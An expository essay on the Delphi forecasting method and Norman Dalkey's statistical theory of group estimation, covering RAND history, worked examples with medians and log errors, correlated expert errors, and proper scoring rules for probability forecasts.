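# The Delphi method and Dalkey's theory of group estimation

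## What the Delphi method is and where it came from

The Delphi method produces a single estimate or forecast from a group of experts without having them meet. A facilitator sends the experts a questionnaire, which they answer in private. The facilitator then summarises the answers, sends everyone the summary and asks the same questions again. Each pass is called a round. After the last round, the facilitator takes a statistic of the individual answers, usually the median, as the group's answer.

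Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California, that grew out of a US Air Force contract, devised the Delphi method around 1950. One of them, the logician Norman Dalkey, later tested it in the laboratory and tried to explain mathematically why a group's estimate should be more accurate than an individual's. The method has since spread well beyond its military origins. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) reports a September 2008 database search that found 105 publications on Delphi studies, with far more in the health sciences than in any other field. Studies from that year dealt with back pain, neonatal care and the electricity supply of Kerala.

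### The trouble with advisers and committees

Decisions often depend on a number that nobody knows, such as the year in which a technology will work or the size of a market that does not exist yet. The data may be incomplete or wrong. Worse, there may be no theory for turning data into an answer. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, thought this was probably the normal condition of policy analysis, and he disliked how analysts coped with it. They based the study on whatever good data and sound models they had and left everything else to a final step called "interpretation of results". In that step they relied on terms like "judgment" and "wisdom", and nobody could say what separated good judgment from bad.

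A decision-maker can ask people who know the field, but equally competent people give different answers. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) treated this disagreement as the practical sign of opinion rather than solid knowledge. A decision-maker with six advisers and six numbers can listen to just one adviser, chosen for reasons ranging from friendship to professional reputation. This removes the disagreement but doesn't show whether the chosen number is any good. The decision-maker can also convene a committee and let the members talk until they reach a common view.

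Dalkey's case for Delphi rests on three problems with committees. The member who talks most tends to determine the group's opinion, but the psychological studies Dalkey relied on found no significant correlation between a person's influence on a group and their competence in the problem. Much of the discussion is what he called noise, meaning remarks that serve the interests of the speaker or the group and are irrelevant to the question, even when they sound relevant. Members also feel pressure to conform. Dalkey cited experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which many people misjudged the length of plainly visible lines after everyone else in the room had given the wrong answer.

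### Three features

Delphi has a feature to counter each of these faults. Anonymity guards against the dominant individual. Panelists answer through a questionnaire or a computer, and none of them learns who gave which answer, so nobody's rank or eloquence can sway the others. In Gordon's account the early rule was stricter, and no panelist knew who else was taking part. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) gives another reason for anonymity, taken from two of Dalkey's RAND colleagues, the mathematician Olaf Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. People hate to abandon an opinion they have stated in public, but on a questionnaire they can change their minds without anyone noticing.

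Dalkey's remedy for noise was repeated rounds with controlled feedback. Panelists see only what the facilitator passes on from the others, usually a few numbers and sometimes a digest of reasons. This cuts out digressions, but it also gives considerable power to the facilitator, who has to decide which arguments go into the digest and how to word them. Gordon says that the RAND researchers rewrote the reasons for extreme opinions to give them all equal weight, which was itself a judgment about how much weight they deserved.

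The statistical group response is Dalkey's remedy for pressure to conform. A formula produces the group's answer, so the panel does not have to agree, and he regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome. He thought it was probably more important that the final figure takes in every member's opinion, including the opinions of those a committee would have talked over.

Anonymity does not remove all social pressure from a Delphi study. A panelist who learns that most of the others gave a much lower figure is still under some pressure. Dalkey acknowledged this in 1967. Answers in a Delphi study usually converge, meaning that their spread narrows from round to round, and he named three causes that were clearly at work: social pressure, further thought about the problem, and information from the feedback. He could not yet say how much each contributed.

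### A panel of five

A small invented study shows the arithmetic. A city wants to know how many weeks its port would need to reopen after a severe earthquake. The facilitator asks five engineers, who give these answers:

| Panelist | Round one (weeks) | Round two (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 10 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 16 |
| D | 20 | 20 |
| E | 50 | 30 |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. With five answers, it is the third, so the first-round median is 14 weeks. The quartiles mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Statisticians calculate them in several ways for small groups. Under one common convention, the lower quartile of five answers is the second (10 weeks) and the upper quartile is the fourth (20 weeks). The interquartile range is the interval between the quartiles, here 10 to 20 weeks, and holds the middle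 half of the answers.

The facilitator could have used the mean, which is 20 weeks (100 divided by 5), but a single extreme answer can change the mean a lot. If E had written 500 instead of 50, the mean would have risen to 110 weeks, while the median would have stayed at 14. By 1967, Dalkey had tried several statistics and found the median the most useful.

Before round two, the facilitator tells the five panelists the median and the quartiles. A and E, whose answers lie outside the interquartile range, also have to give reasons. A writes that ships can unload onto barges long before the quays are sound. E writes that the cranes would have to be built to order abroad. The facilitator passes on both reasons without names, and the panel answers again. The new median, 16 weeks, is the group's answer, although four of the five panelists gave some other figure. The interquartile range is now 12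 to 20 weeks, and the full spread has shrunk from 44 weeks to 21.

Suppose the earthquake comes and the port takes 45 weeks. The median has improved only slightly, from 31 weeks too low in round one to 29 weeks too low in round two. The panel agrees more closely than before, but the upper end of its range is still 25 weeks too low. E, who knew about the cranes, has gone from 5 weeks too high to 15 weeks too low. With other numbers, the panel could have converged on an accurate estimate. The example shows only that convergence and accuracy are separate, and that the facilitator can see convergence during the study but can't check accuracy until the outcome is known.

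Real studies usually had more rounds. Brown describes a four-round version, using world population in the year 2000 as the example. Panelists first give a figure and rate their own competence on the question. In round two they see the median and the interquartile range, revise their figures if they wish, and explain their reasons. In Brown's example, panelists with low figures cite better birth control, and those with high figures cite falling death rates. In round three each panelist reads a summary of these reasons and says which are unconvincing and why. In round four they also see the counter-arguments and give a final estimate. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, asks only the people outside the interquartile range to defend or re-evaluate their answers. This saves work, but only the minority has to argue, and a panelist who has no good reason for an answer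 near the median never has to admit it. The later rounds may also not be worth the effort, since most of the narrowing happens between the first round and the second, according to Dalkey (1968) in *Experiments in Group Prediction*.

### Before Delphi: handicappers and staff predictions

RAND began as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent corporation in 1948. Its Air Force clients had questions they couldn't answer from the experience of earlier wars. *Experts, Social Scientists, and Techniques of Prognosis in Cold War America* (Dayé, 2020) describes the mood as a "culture of insecurity". Nobody in Washington knew how far the Soviet bomb programme had got, and strategists suspected that the atomic bomb had made most of what they knew about war obsolete. Civilian experts took on these questions, and RAND's mathematicians wanted to know how far to trust them.

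So they started by checking predictions. In the memorandum *An Experiment in Estimation*, Olaf Helmer, writing as Helmer-Hirschberg (1947), proposed measuring how reliably the available staff could predict. He suggested two further experiments, on the effects of group size and extra information. Gordon, who worked with Helmer in the 1960s, recalls a project on horse-racing tips. Handicappers are experts of a sort who publish forecasts every day, and anyone can check them within 24 hours. The researchers looked for a way of combining the tips that would do better than any single tipster.

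A larger study by Abraham Kaplan and two colleagues, on predicting social and technological events, followed in 1948. Dalkey later reported that precise and definite predictions were somewhat more likely to succeed, and that people with better general knowledge, as measured by a standard achievement test, did slightly better. Both effects largely disappeared when the researchers combined the individual predictions into group predictions. This suggested that pooling answers made it less important to find the best adviser.

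The experts in this work never reacted to one another's answers. Other forecasters had used expert opinion before, as Dayé points out. The RAND researchers next added interaction among the experts, controlled by the people running the study.

### Seven experts and the bomb

In the first Delphi experiment, experts took the view of a Soviet planner who wanted to cripple American arms production. They judged which industries he should attack and estimated how many atomic bombs of the Hiroshima type it would take to reduce munitions output by a given amount. Dayé dates the experiment to 1951, and the secret report on it dates from November of that year. Dalkey, writing in 1969, put it in 1953, which must be a slip if the report's date is right. The public did not learn of the experiment for a decade. The standard account is Dalkey and Helmer (1963), *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI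 Method to the Use of Experts*, which RAND describes as an abridged and revised version of a report from a series with the internal name "Project Delphi".

According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. The experts were hidden from one another, but Dalkey and Helmer interviewed each of them, a step that the usual definition of the method leaves out. After the first questionnaire, they asked each expert to explain the reasoning behind the estimate and break the total down by industry. After the third, they interviewed everyone again to clear up ambiguities.

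The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a ratio of 100 to 1. Brown writes that by the last round, the ratio of the largest answer to the smallest had fallen to about 3 to 1. Heise online gives the figures as 167 and 360 bombs, a ratio of just over 2 to 1. The two accounts probably differ because the facilitators adjusted the experts' last answers. Dayé tabulates "final" and "corrected final" estimates separately. If the narrower range is the corrected one, some of the agreement in it came from the facilitators rather than the panel.

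The experts also agreed less than the ratio suggests. Their estimates of how many bombs an attack would need were close, but Brown notes that they chose quite different sets of targets, with only the steel industry common to all.

The experiment could not show whether the final range was close to the truth, because there was no true value to compare the estimates with. Dalkey wrote in 1967, citing the bombing study among his references, that when answers cannot be checked, all one can say is that opinions converge. In that paper he used "reliability" to mean the range of the estimates, so a panel could be highly reliable and still be wrong. This definition helps in interpreting the 1963 article's stated aim, "the most reliable opinion consensus".

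The study also had no comparison group, so even the convergence is hard to interpret. The experts might have moved closer together simply because they had several weeks to think. A small RAND experiment in 1964 suggests this is plausible. Its subjects answered twenty questions with known answers, and some of them went through a second round without feedback. The answers of the group without feedback also converged, and Brown reports that the panel with feedback was no more accurate than that group on the second round.

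Dalkey valued the bombing study for what it revealed about the experts' reasoning. When the experts explained their estimates, they showed how they thought bombs, factories and output were related. The researchers used these explanations to outline a formal model, which they later worked out in detail. Dalkey called Delphi one of the most efficient ways he knew to uncover the implicit models behind opinions in "soft" areas.

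### A method that kept changing

The method is named after the Greek oracle at Delphi, and Gordon says its inventors meant the name as a joke. Dalkey thought the name was misleading because little about the procedure was oracular. The earliest papers gave no rule for the number of rounds (Shape of Code, *Delphi and group estimation*, 2021). By 1967, Helmer was describing a standard sequence of four questionnaires, and the procedure no longer included interviews.

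In his history, Dayé traces a less visible change in what the researchers thought experts were doing. He distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction, in his usage, comes without evidence, and its credibility depends wholly on the authority of the person who makes it. A forecast rests on evidence that the forecaster assesses with specialist training and some judgment. In the 1948 study, researchers asked experts for predictions, while in the bombing study, with its interviews and breakdown by industry, they asked for forecasts. In the late 1950s, Helmer and Rescher provided a philosophical basis for this second approach in their "epistemology of the inexact sciences", arguing that experts could deliver forecasts under certain conditions. Yet the long-range forecasting study of 1963–64, which made Delphi famous, went back to treating expert answers as predictions, a reversal Dayé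 finds curious.

Dayé also sees a circularity in Delphi. Officials who did not know what was coming asked scientific experts how to find out, and the experts proposed asking scientific experts. On his reading, the experts themselves hardly noticed. The circularity does not make the answers wrong, but it means that confidence in Delphi has to come from something other than the panel's standing, most obviously from checks against known outcomes.

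Later users have also disagreed about the method's purpose. Gordon considers only anonymity and feedback essential. He thinks the value of a Delphi study lies in the ideas it brings out, including the arguments for extreme positions, and he warns that the results hold for that one panel and might not recur with another. *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a 2023 bibliometric study, defines the method by its search for consensus and adds that people often treat expert consensus as a form of evidence. Dalkey, by contrast, made no particular attempt to reach unanimity and expected a spread of opinion at the end.

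### Knowledge, opinion and speculation

In 1969 Dalkey sorted the information used in decisions by how much evidence supports it. At one end is knowledge, which is highly confirmed. His model was the tested propositions of natural science, but he also counted plain facts, such as that unsupported objects fall, and most of the working rules of technology. At the other end is speculation, which has little or no evidence behind it. Between them is a broad region where people have some basis for a belief but not enough to call it knowledge. Dalkey placed the Delphi method in this region, which he called "opinion" for lack of a better name.

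Dalkey considered judgment, insight and wisdom to be flattering names for kinds of opinion. "Wisdom is opinion with charisma", he added in a footnote. He objected to dismissing everything that isn't knowledge as speculation, because that discards beliefs that are right more often than not, or at least fairly often. He objected equally to analysts who try to treat every question as a matter of knowledge. An opinion has a middling chance of being true, so anyone who uses one has to accept a reasonable chance that it is false.

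Delphi is meant for opinion, the region between knowledge and speculation. Where knowledge exists, a reference book or a calculation will do better than a panel. Where there is only speculation, Dalkey doubted that refining it would help a decision-maker much, though he suspected that most big policy decisions contain more than a little of it. The borders between these regions are fuzzy, and there is no practical, objective measure of how much evidence supports a statement. The bombing question lay across one of these borders, because economists knew a good deal about steel mills but nobody had ever watched an industrial economy go on working under atomic attack. Dalkey was more worried about long-range forecasting, the use that made the method popular. He wrote that a large part of it was "at least within the area of opinion, and possibly worse".

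## Dalkey's theory for numerical estimates

Juries, boards and legislatures all rest on the adage that two heads are better than one. In 1969 Dalkey generalised it to "n heads are better than one" and tried to work out when it holds. It is a tautology that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one of its members, and also at least as much misinformation. The result therefore depends on the group's procedure, since a bad one may collect the misinformation and lose the relevant information.

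Dalkey thought the rule was itself very close to a tautology when the answer is a number and the decision-maker can't tell which experts know more. The decision-maker can then either pick an expert at random or take a statistic of all the answers. Dalkey argued that the statistic is at least as good a choice, without assuming anything about how the answers are spread or where the true answer lies.

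### What the median and the mean guarantee

At least half of the answers are no closer to the true value T than the median is. Suppose T lies above the median. At least half of the answers are at or below the median, so each of them is at least as far from T as the median is. If T lies below the median, the same argument works for the answers at or above it.

For the mean, Dalkey used a different yardstick, the average individual error. The error of the mean is the average of the signed errors, xᵢ − T. Overestimates and underestimates cancel in that average, but they don't cancel when we average their absolute sizes. So

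|mean − T| = |(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − T)| ≤ (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − T|.

The gain from this cancelling depends on two totals: the amount by which the high answers overshoot the truth, and the amount by which the low answers undershoot it. The mean's error is smaller than the average individual error by twice the smaller total, divided by the number of answers, n. If every answer is on the same side of the truth, the smaller total is zero and averaging does not reduce the error.

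Dalkey noted that the two guarantees are not equivalent. If the true value is 100, the answers 90, 95, 105, 110 and 1,000 have a mean of 280. The mean's error of 180 is just below the average individual error of 186, but four of the five answers are far closer to the true value. For the same true value, the answers 50, 50, 50, 100 and 100 have a median of 50, whose error of 50 is well above the average individual error of 30.

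He also called his claim "a very weak statement", and it is, because it only compares the group with a member drawn at random. It puts no limit on the size of the group's error, and the best member may do far better than the group. Dalkey added that when the range of answers includes the truth, the median is generally closer to it than more than half of the group. But in the invented port study, the truth lay within the range of the first-round answers, and the median was closer to it than only two of the five answers were.

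More than fifty years later, the mathematician Roger Cooke tested how much averaging improves real experts' estimates. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) proves the inequality for percentage errors and applies it to 40 panels, with 698 experts and 586 quantities whose true values were known. Averaging the experts' estimates lowered the error by a mean of only 0.009 per panel, on a scale where 1 is an error as large as the true value. Some estimates were wildly wrong, and the others can't cancel an estimate that is a million times too high. One panel's average missed by eight orders of magnitude.

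Dalkey's condition that nobody can tell the experts apart also matters a great deal in Cooke's data. The averaged estimates had a mean percentage error above 23,000 on the same scale. Choosing the expert in each panel whose probability ranges best matched the outcomes would have cut the error to 6.3, although Cooke identified those experts from the same questions used to calculate the error.

### Experts as a biased instrument

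Dalkey later placed the n-heads argument in a broader framework. In *Toward a Theory of Group Estimation* (1975), a chapter in Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff's collection on Delphi, he borrowed from the theory of errors, which physicists use to combine repeated measurements. This approach treats each expert's answer as a reading from an instrument with random error, and the experts' skill and knowledge as properties of the instrument. The centre of the readings is the best estimate, and their spread gives a range of confidence around it. Dalkey wrote that this view was most popular in the Soviet Union, and that a rough, unstated version of it underlay much of the statistics in applied Delphi studies. He knew of nobody who had turned it into a coherent theory.

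To compare readings across questions, he needed a common scale. He used the log error:

log error = |ln(answer ÷ true value)|.

If the true value is 100, answers of 50 and 200 both have a log error of 0.69. Being wrong by a factor of ten in either direction gives 2.30. Measured by plain difference, 200 would be twice as far off as 50, and a positive answer that was too low could never miss by as much as 100. The log error works only for positive quantities. The RAND experimenters asked only about these, except for one question, included by accident, about the lowest temperature ever recorded in Florida. Dalkey said that quantities with both positive and negative values were rare in applied studies, and that he couldn't tell whether practitioners didn't need them or were avoiding them.

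### Why the answers spread out in ratios

The logarithmic scale also fits the way people's answers differ. In RAND's 1968 experiments, students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Two answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey adjusted the first-round answers so that every question had the same centre and spread, then pooled them. The pooled answers closely followed a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms formed the bell shape of a normal distribution. For single questions, he said only that the answers were compatible with such a curve. He interpreted the lognormal pattern as a sign that the students were thinking in ratios, about the rough size of the answer, as much as about its exact value.

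Errors that multiply would produce this pattern. Suppose a student estimates the number of telephones by multiplying Africa's population, the share of people living in towns and the number of telephones per town-dweller. If these three figures are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.5 times their true values, the answer is 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the truth. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many small independent terms tends towards a normal distribution. So if each answer is the truth multiplied by many independent random factors, the answers are lognormal. If the errors added up instead, the answers themselves would be normally distributed.

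The natural way to find the centre of a bell curve is to average. Averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting back gives the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n answers. The median estimates the same value, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the answers and a bell curve's median is also its mean. Dalkey therefore considered the median a reasonable substitute for the geometric mean.

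For lognormal answers, the arithmetic mean exceeds the median by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, reported an average σ of 1.9 for 160 almanac questions. At that spread, the arithmetic mean is about six times the median. Cooke averaged his experts' estimates arithmetically, so his poor results are evidence against the arithmetic mean more than against Dalkey's choice.

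The lognormal pattern in students' answers to almanac questions also appears in forecasts. In their introduction to Dalkey's chapter, Linstone and Turoff report that Joseph Martino found a very good fit in a company's technology forecasts of 1,500 events. Dalkey and Brown found a very good fit for 40 short-range predictions. Brockhoff, in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, pointed out that two kinds of question can have the same type of curve with different parameters. Dalkey and Brown's data support this, since σ was only 1.4 for the predictions.

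Rough Type's *The wisdom of statistically manipulated crowds*, a blog post on a later experiment, objects to replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean. The researchers switched because a few huge overestimates had ruined the arithmetic mean, and the post argues that this manufactured a wise crowd by "massaging" the results. The complaint is fair if analysts try one statistic after another until they hit the truth. But Dalkey's reason for choosing the median or geometric mean depends only on the answers being lognormal, which analysts can see before anyone knows the truth.

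### Two panels of four

Two small invented panels show what the geometric mean can and can't do. The true value is 100 in both cases.

| | Scattered panel | Tight panel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 20, 50, 200, 400 | 20, 30, 50, 60 |
| Geometric mean | about 95 | about 37 |
| Average individual log error | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Log error of the geometric mean | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation of the log answers | 1.17 | 0.43 |

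Individuals in both panels are typically wrong by a factor of about three. In the scattered panel, the high and low answers nearly cancel, so the group estimate is almost exactly right. In the tight panel, every answer is too low, so the errors don't cancel. The group's log error equals the average individual log error, which means pooling doesn't improve accuracy. A facilitator who didn't know the true value would probably trust the tight panel more.

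An identity that writers on the wisdom of crowds often call the diversity prediction theorem makes the comparison exact. Write yᵢ for ln(xᵢ/T), the signed log error of panelist i, and ȳ for the average of these. Each yᵢ is the sum of two parts, (yᵢ − ȳ) and ȳ. When we square this sum and average over the panel, the cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

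ȳ² = (1/n) Σyᵢ² − (1/n) Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

The group's squared error equals the average squared individual error minus the diversity of the answers. This is 1.368 − 1.365 = 0.003 for the scattered panel and 1.20 − 0.19 = 1.01 for the tight panel.

The tight panel gains a little here, 0.19, although it gained nothing in the table. Squaring penalises large misses heavily, and using a middle figure removes the risk of randomly picking the panelist who said 20. Whether pooling helps a one-sided panel therefore depends on how much worse a large miss is than a small one.

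By the identity, a facilitator who recruits someone who disagrees with the panel improves the group estimate only if diversity rises by more than the average individual error. If a fifth person joins the tight panel and answers 5, diversity rises, but the average individual error rises by more, and the geometric mean falls from 37 to 25. An answer of 500 would instead raise the geometric mean to 62. That answer is wrong by a factor of five, as wrong as that of the panel's worst member, but it helps because the error is in the other direction.

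### Why more panelists stop helping

Dalkey found that larger groups were more accurate, and that the error was still falling at 29 members, the largest size he tried. Reliability also rose with size. By 1969 he defined reliability as the average correlation between the medians of paired groups over twenty questions, and no longer as the range of the estimates. But he assembled all these groups on paper, by drawing answers at random from the experimental data. He remarked that real advisory groups are probably never random samples of the available experts. Brockhoff similarly objected that the benefit of size depends on individual errors cancelling, which may not happen in a real group.

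A simple model shows what happens when it doesn't. Let each panelist's signed log error be b + eᵢ. The constant b is a bias that everyone shares on every question. The random part eᵢ has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ, and any two panelists' random errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the panel's average contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by n². Adding the squared bias and simplifying gives

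expected squared group error = b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows, so the expression cannot fall below the sum of the other two. For σ = 1, the table gives the square root of this expression, which is the typical size of the group's log error.

| Panelists | Independent, no bias | ρ = 0.3, no bias | ρ = 0.3, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.17 |
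| 5 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

If panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and no bias, an infinitely large panel is only as accurate as about three independent people (1/ρ). Dalkey pointed out in 1975 that people who never meet and answer separately may still not be independent, since they could have read the same book the day before. So anonymity doesn't remove this problem. Reliability in his 1969 sense can't reveal it either, because two panels that share a mistake will agree with each other.

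If ρ is negative, meaning that panelists' errors tend to go in opposite directions, the group's error falls faster than it would with independent panelists. According to *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, the favourable theoretical results on group accuracy rely on independence or negative correlation and on a good rule for combining the answers, though some of the conditions can be relaxed. The formula is slightly less strict, since the first few extra panelists are well worth having even when errors are positively correlated.

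Real experts are far from independent. Cooke worked out where each true value fell in each expert's probability distribution and found an average correlation between experts of 0.39. He also found that the error of the averaged estimates did not fall with panel size and if anything rose slightly. This is weaker evidence against large panels than it seems, because he was comparing different panels on different questions. All the panels also had at least ten experts, and the table suggests that most of the benefit comes before a panel reaches that size.

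### Error and spread

Dalkey found only a weak relationship between how closely a panel agreed and how accurate it was. Across questions, the spread of the first-round answers had a correlation of 0.26 with the log error of the median. This was statistically significant, but he thought it was too low to be interesting.

He then grouped the questions by spread and plotted the average error of each group. The points lay close to a straight line through the origin, so the ratio of average error to spread was nearly constant. Dalkey called this ratio "bias" and was delighted to have found an invariant. The two results are compatible because averaging evens out the luck in single questions. Spread can therefore predict the average error of a group of questions even though it is a poor guide to the error on any one of them.

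The line was also steeper than random sampling error would make it. Dalkey drew a second line for the error he would expect if 14 people's answers were a random sample centred on the truth, and it ran well below the first. Dalkey and Brown's averages suggest the size of the gap. Average error was about 0.6 times average spread for almanac questions and 0.7 times for predictions. Sampling error alone would give a ratio of a little over 0.2 for a group of 20.

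Correlated errors would account for both the constancy and the gap. A mistake that everyone makes moves all the answers together, so it adds to the group's error without adding to the spread. In the model above, with no constant bias, the squared ratio for a large panel is ρ/(1 − ρ). This doesn't depend on σ, so the ratio is the same for easy and hard questions as long as the correlation is. Ratios of 0.6 to 0.7 in groups of about 20 require a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. Cooke measured 0.39, though on a different scale. The model doesn't explain why the correlation should be steady.

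Dalkey offered two explanations of his own. One was that the gap between the lines was a crude measure of how much information the panel lacked. A researcher named Campbell had studied short-range economic forecasts, and the results seemed to support this. Campbell's panelists knew far more about their subject than the students knew about African telephones, and the ratio was only slightly above sampling error. But Campbell had too few cases for a firm result. Later, in about 1972, the ARPA CCBS Project's *Group Judgment Technology*, a research proposal from a team that Dalkey led, reported that the ratio stayed the same over wide ranges of relevant information. If the ratio measured missing information, giving people more facts should have lowered it.

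His other explanation was that the spread was too small. Perhaps each person has a rough probability distribution in mind and reports only its centre. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for quartiles as well as a best estimate and built a combined distribution for the group from the answers. This distribution was three times as wide as the spread of the best estimates. When he stretched the spread in his plot by a factor of three, the observed line fell almost exactly on the sampling line.

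The match is striking, but it doesn't solve the main puzzle of why the group's answer is so far off. Private doubt can explain why people should be less confident in that answer. But if their best estimates scattered independently around the truth, the error of the median would depend on that scatter, not on how unsure each person was.

The project's proposal reports that people generally underestimate uncertain numbers, so part of the error has a known direction. Using the 63rd percentile of the answers instead of the median reduced the average log error by about 30 percent. With a lognormal spread of 1.9, the 63rd percentile is nearly twice the median. The team measured this improvement on answers it had already collected, so it would probably be smaller on new questions. Still, the result suggests that b in the model is not zero, and that someone who knows its sign can remove some of the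 error that adding panelists would not reduce.

Spread may be a better guide to error for forecasts than for facts. Dalkey and Brown found a correlation of 0.63 between spread and error for 32 short-range predictions, compared with 0.39 for almanac questions. These figures are for first-round answers, before feedback. After feedback, the answers converge faster than they approach the truth, so the ratio of error to spread rises.

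### What the theory leaves unexplained

In his 1975 chapter, Dalkey admitted that there was no "theory of the instrument". The analogy does not explain how accurate individual experts are or why the biases in the experimental data are so large. A physicist with a biased thermometer can examine it to find the fault, but Dalkey had no comparable account of how a person arrives at a number.

Dalkey thought a perhaps more serious problem was that nobody could explain why the errors should multiply together. The telephone example describes errors building up within one person's calculation, but the spread in the data is between people, who may have used different methods or simply guessed. For the example to explain that spread, their methods would have to produce similar distributions of error, and Dalkey had no evidence that they do. The lognormal fit doesn't show that errors multiply, since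 people who merely think in rough sizes could produce it too.

Dalkey still thought that the theory of errors fitted the data on numerical estimates better than any other approach. It was also the only approach he knew of in which the group's advantage over a typical member holds whatever the group is estimating. He called it the conservative choice, suited to experts whose judgment is erratic and full of random error. The more ambitious alternative was to measure how well each expert's stated probabilities matched events and use that record to combine their answers. He was inclined to stay conservative for the time being because of "the gaping holes in our knowledge of the estimation process".

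## Dalkey's theory for probabilities

Some questions don't have a quantity as their answer, such as whether engineers will demonstrate controlled nuclear fusion by 1983 or whether it will rain tomorrow. An expert can answer with a probability, but the log error doesn't apply, because a forecast of 0.7 is neither right nor wrong once the event has happened. The second half of the theory in Dalkey's 1975 chapter therefore has its own rules for grading forecasters and combining their forecasts.

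### Realism curves

It takes a long record of forecasts to judge a forecaster well. For each probability the forecaster has used, such as 0.7, one can calculate how often the events given that probability happened. Dalkey called the graph of these frequencies against the stated probabilities a realism curve. For a fully realistic forecaster it is a straight diagonal, because events given a probability of 0.7 happen 70 percent of the time. The typical curve he drew was flatter, because events that people called very likely happened less often than they had said, and events they called very unlikely happened more often.

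If the curve were stable, an analyst could use it to correct the forecasts. For example, if the events an expert calls 90 percent likely happen 75 percent of the time, the analyst would read 0.9 as 0.75. But in a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain every day is perfectly realistic even if they know nothing about tomorrow's weather in particular. Dalkey therefore also wanted forecasts to be definite, meaning close to 0 or 1. He proposed measuring an expert's knowledge by a score that rewards both realism and definiteness, averaged over many forecasts.

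All this was largely hypothetical in 1975. Nobody had detailed realism curves for the kinds of experts and subjects that applied studies needed. Dalkey didn't know whether a person's curve was stable, whether it carried over from one subject to another, or how much training and group pressure would change it.

### Scores that reward honesty

A scoring rule can give forecasters an incentive to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happens, and they believe that rain has a probability of 0.7. An honest report has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting certainty of rain has an expected score of 0.7.

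Dalkey required a rule under which it doesn't. Let qⱼ be the probability that the forecaster really gives to event j, rⱼ the probability they report, and Sⱼ the score if event j happens. The honesty condition is

Σqⱼ Sⱼ(q) ≥ Σqⱼ Sⱼ(r), for every possible report r.

In other words, forecasters expect no report to score higher than an honest one. Statisticians call rules that meet this condition proper. The condition also holds if q stands for the objective probabilities, so a proper rule rewards accuracy as well as honesty.

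Dalkey chose the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the event that happened. He allowed for a multiplier and an added constant, but the simplest form is

Sⱼ(r) = ln rⱼ.

The best possible score is 0, which a forecaster gets by assigning probability 1 to the event that occurs. All other scores are negative. With two outcomes, a forecaster who believes the probability of one is q but reports r has an expected score of q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). The slope with respect to r is q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is zero only when r = q, where the expected score is highest. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected score of −0.61 for reporting 0.7 and −0.76 for reporting 0.9.

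When there are more than two outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule that ignores how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the events that didn't happen. Abramson, in *Some Selected Consensus Approaches*, a survey written at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds that equivalent forecasts get the same score. For example, a forecaster can give two events a joint probability of 0.2, or give the first 0.5 and the second 0.4 if the first happens. If both happen, the scores are equal because ln 0.5 + ln 0.4 = ln 0.2. The drawback is that a forecaster who calls an event impossible gets a score of minus infinity if it happens. Dalkey considered this a small practical difficulty, to be handled by setting a minimum for very small probabilities.

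The score does not measure how firmly a forecaster holds a probability. Dalkey compared an ordinary coin that someone has tossed several times with an oddly shaped one that they have never tossed. They might answer 0.5 for both coins and get the same score, though they have far less reason for the second answer.

### When a coin beats an expert

Theories of subjective probability usually assume that as people know less about a yes-or-no question, their chance of answering it correctly falls to 50 percent and no lower. Dalkey pointed out that designers of intelligence and achievement tests instead define a question's difficulty by the proportion of people who get it right, which falls towards zero for the hardest questions. A little knowledge can make people more likely to answer wrongly than if they had guessed. For example, Reno, Nevada, is west of Los Angeles, but many people say it is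 east because they know that Nevada is east of California and forget that the coast slants.

Dalkey had no good data on experts, but he saw no reason why they should be exempt. He wrote that if someone could identify these questions in advance, "a good fair coin would be better than an expert". It is doubtful that anyone could, but a person who did would do better still by reversing the expert's answers.

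A realism curve won't identify misleading questions, because it averages over all questions. Suppose an expert always gives a probability of 0.7 and is right on 90 percent of ordinary questions but only 30 percent of misleading ones. If a third of the questions are misleading, the expert is right 70 percent of the time and looks perfectly realistic.

### The normalised geometric mean

Dalkey had favoured the geometric mean for quantities because it suits errors that multiply. He used it for probabilities because the group's logarithmic score is then never worse than the average of its members' scores, whatever the outcome.

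The facilitator takes the geometric mean of the n members' probabilities for each possible event. These means usually add up to less than 1, so the facilitator multiplies them all by a constant, C, that brings the total to 1. If rᵢⱼ is member i's probability for event j, the group's probability is

Gⱼ = C × (r₁ⱼ × r₂ⱼ × … × rₙⱼ)^(1/n).
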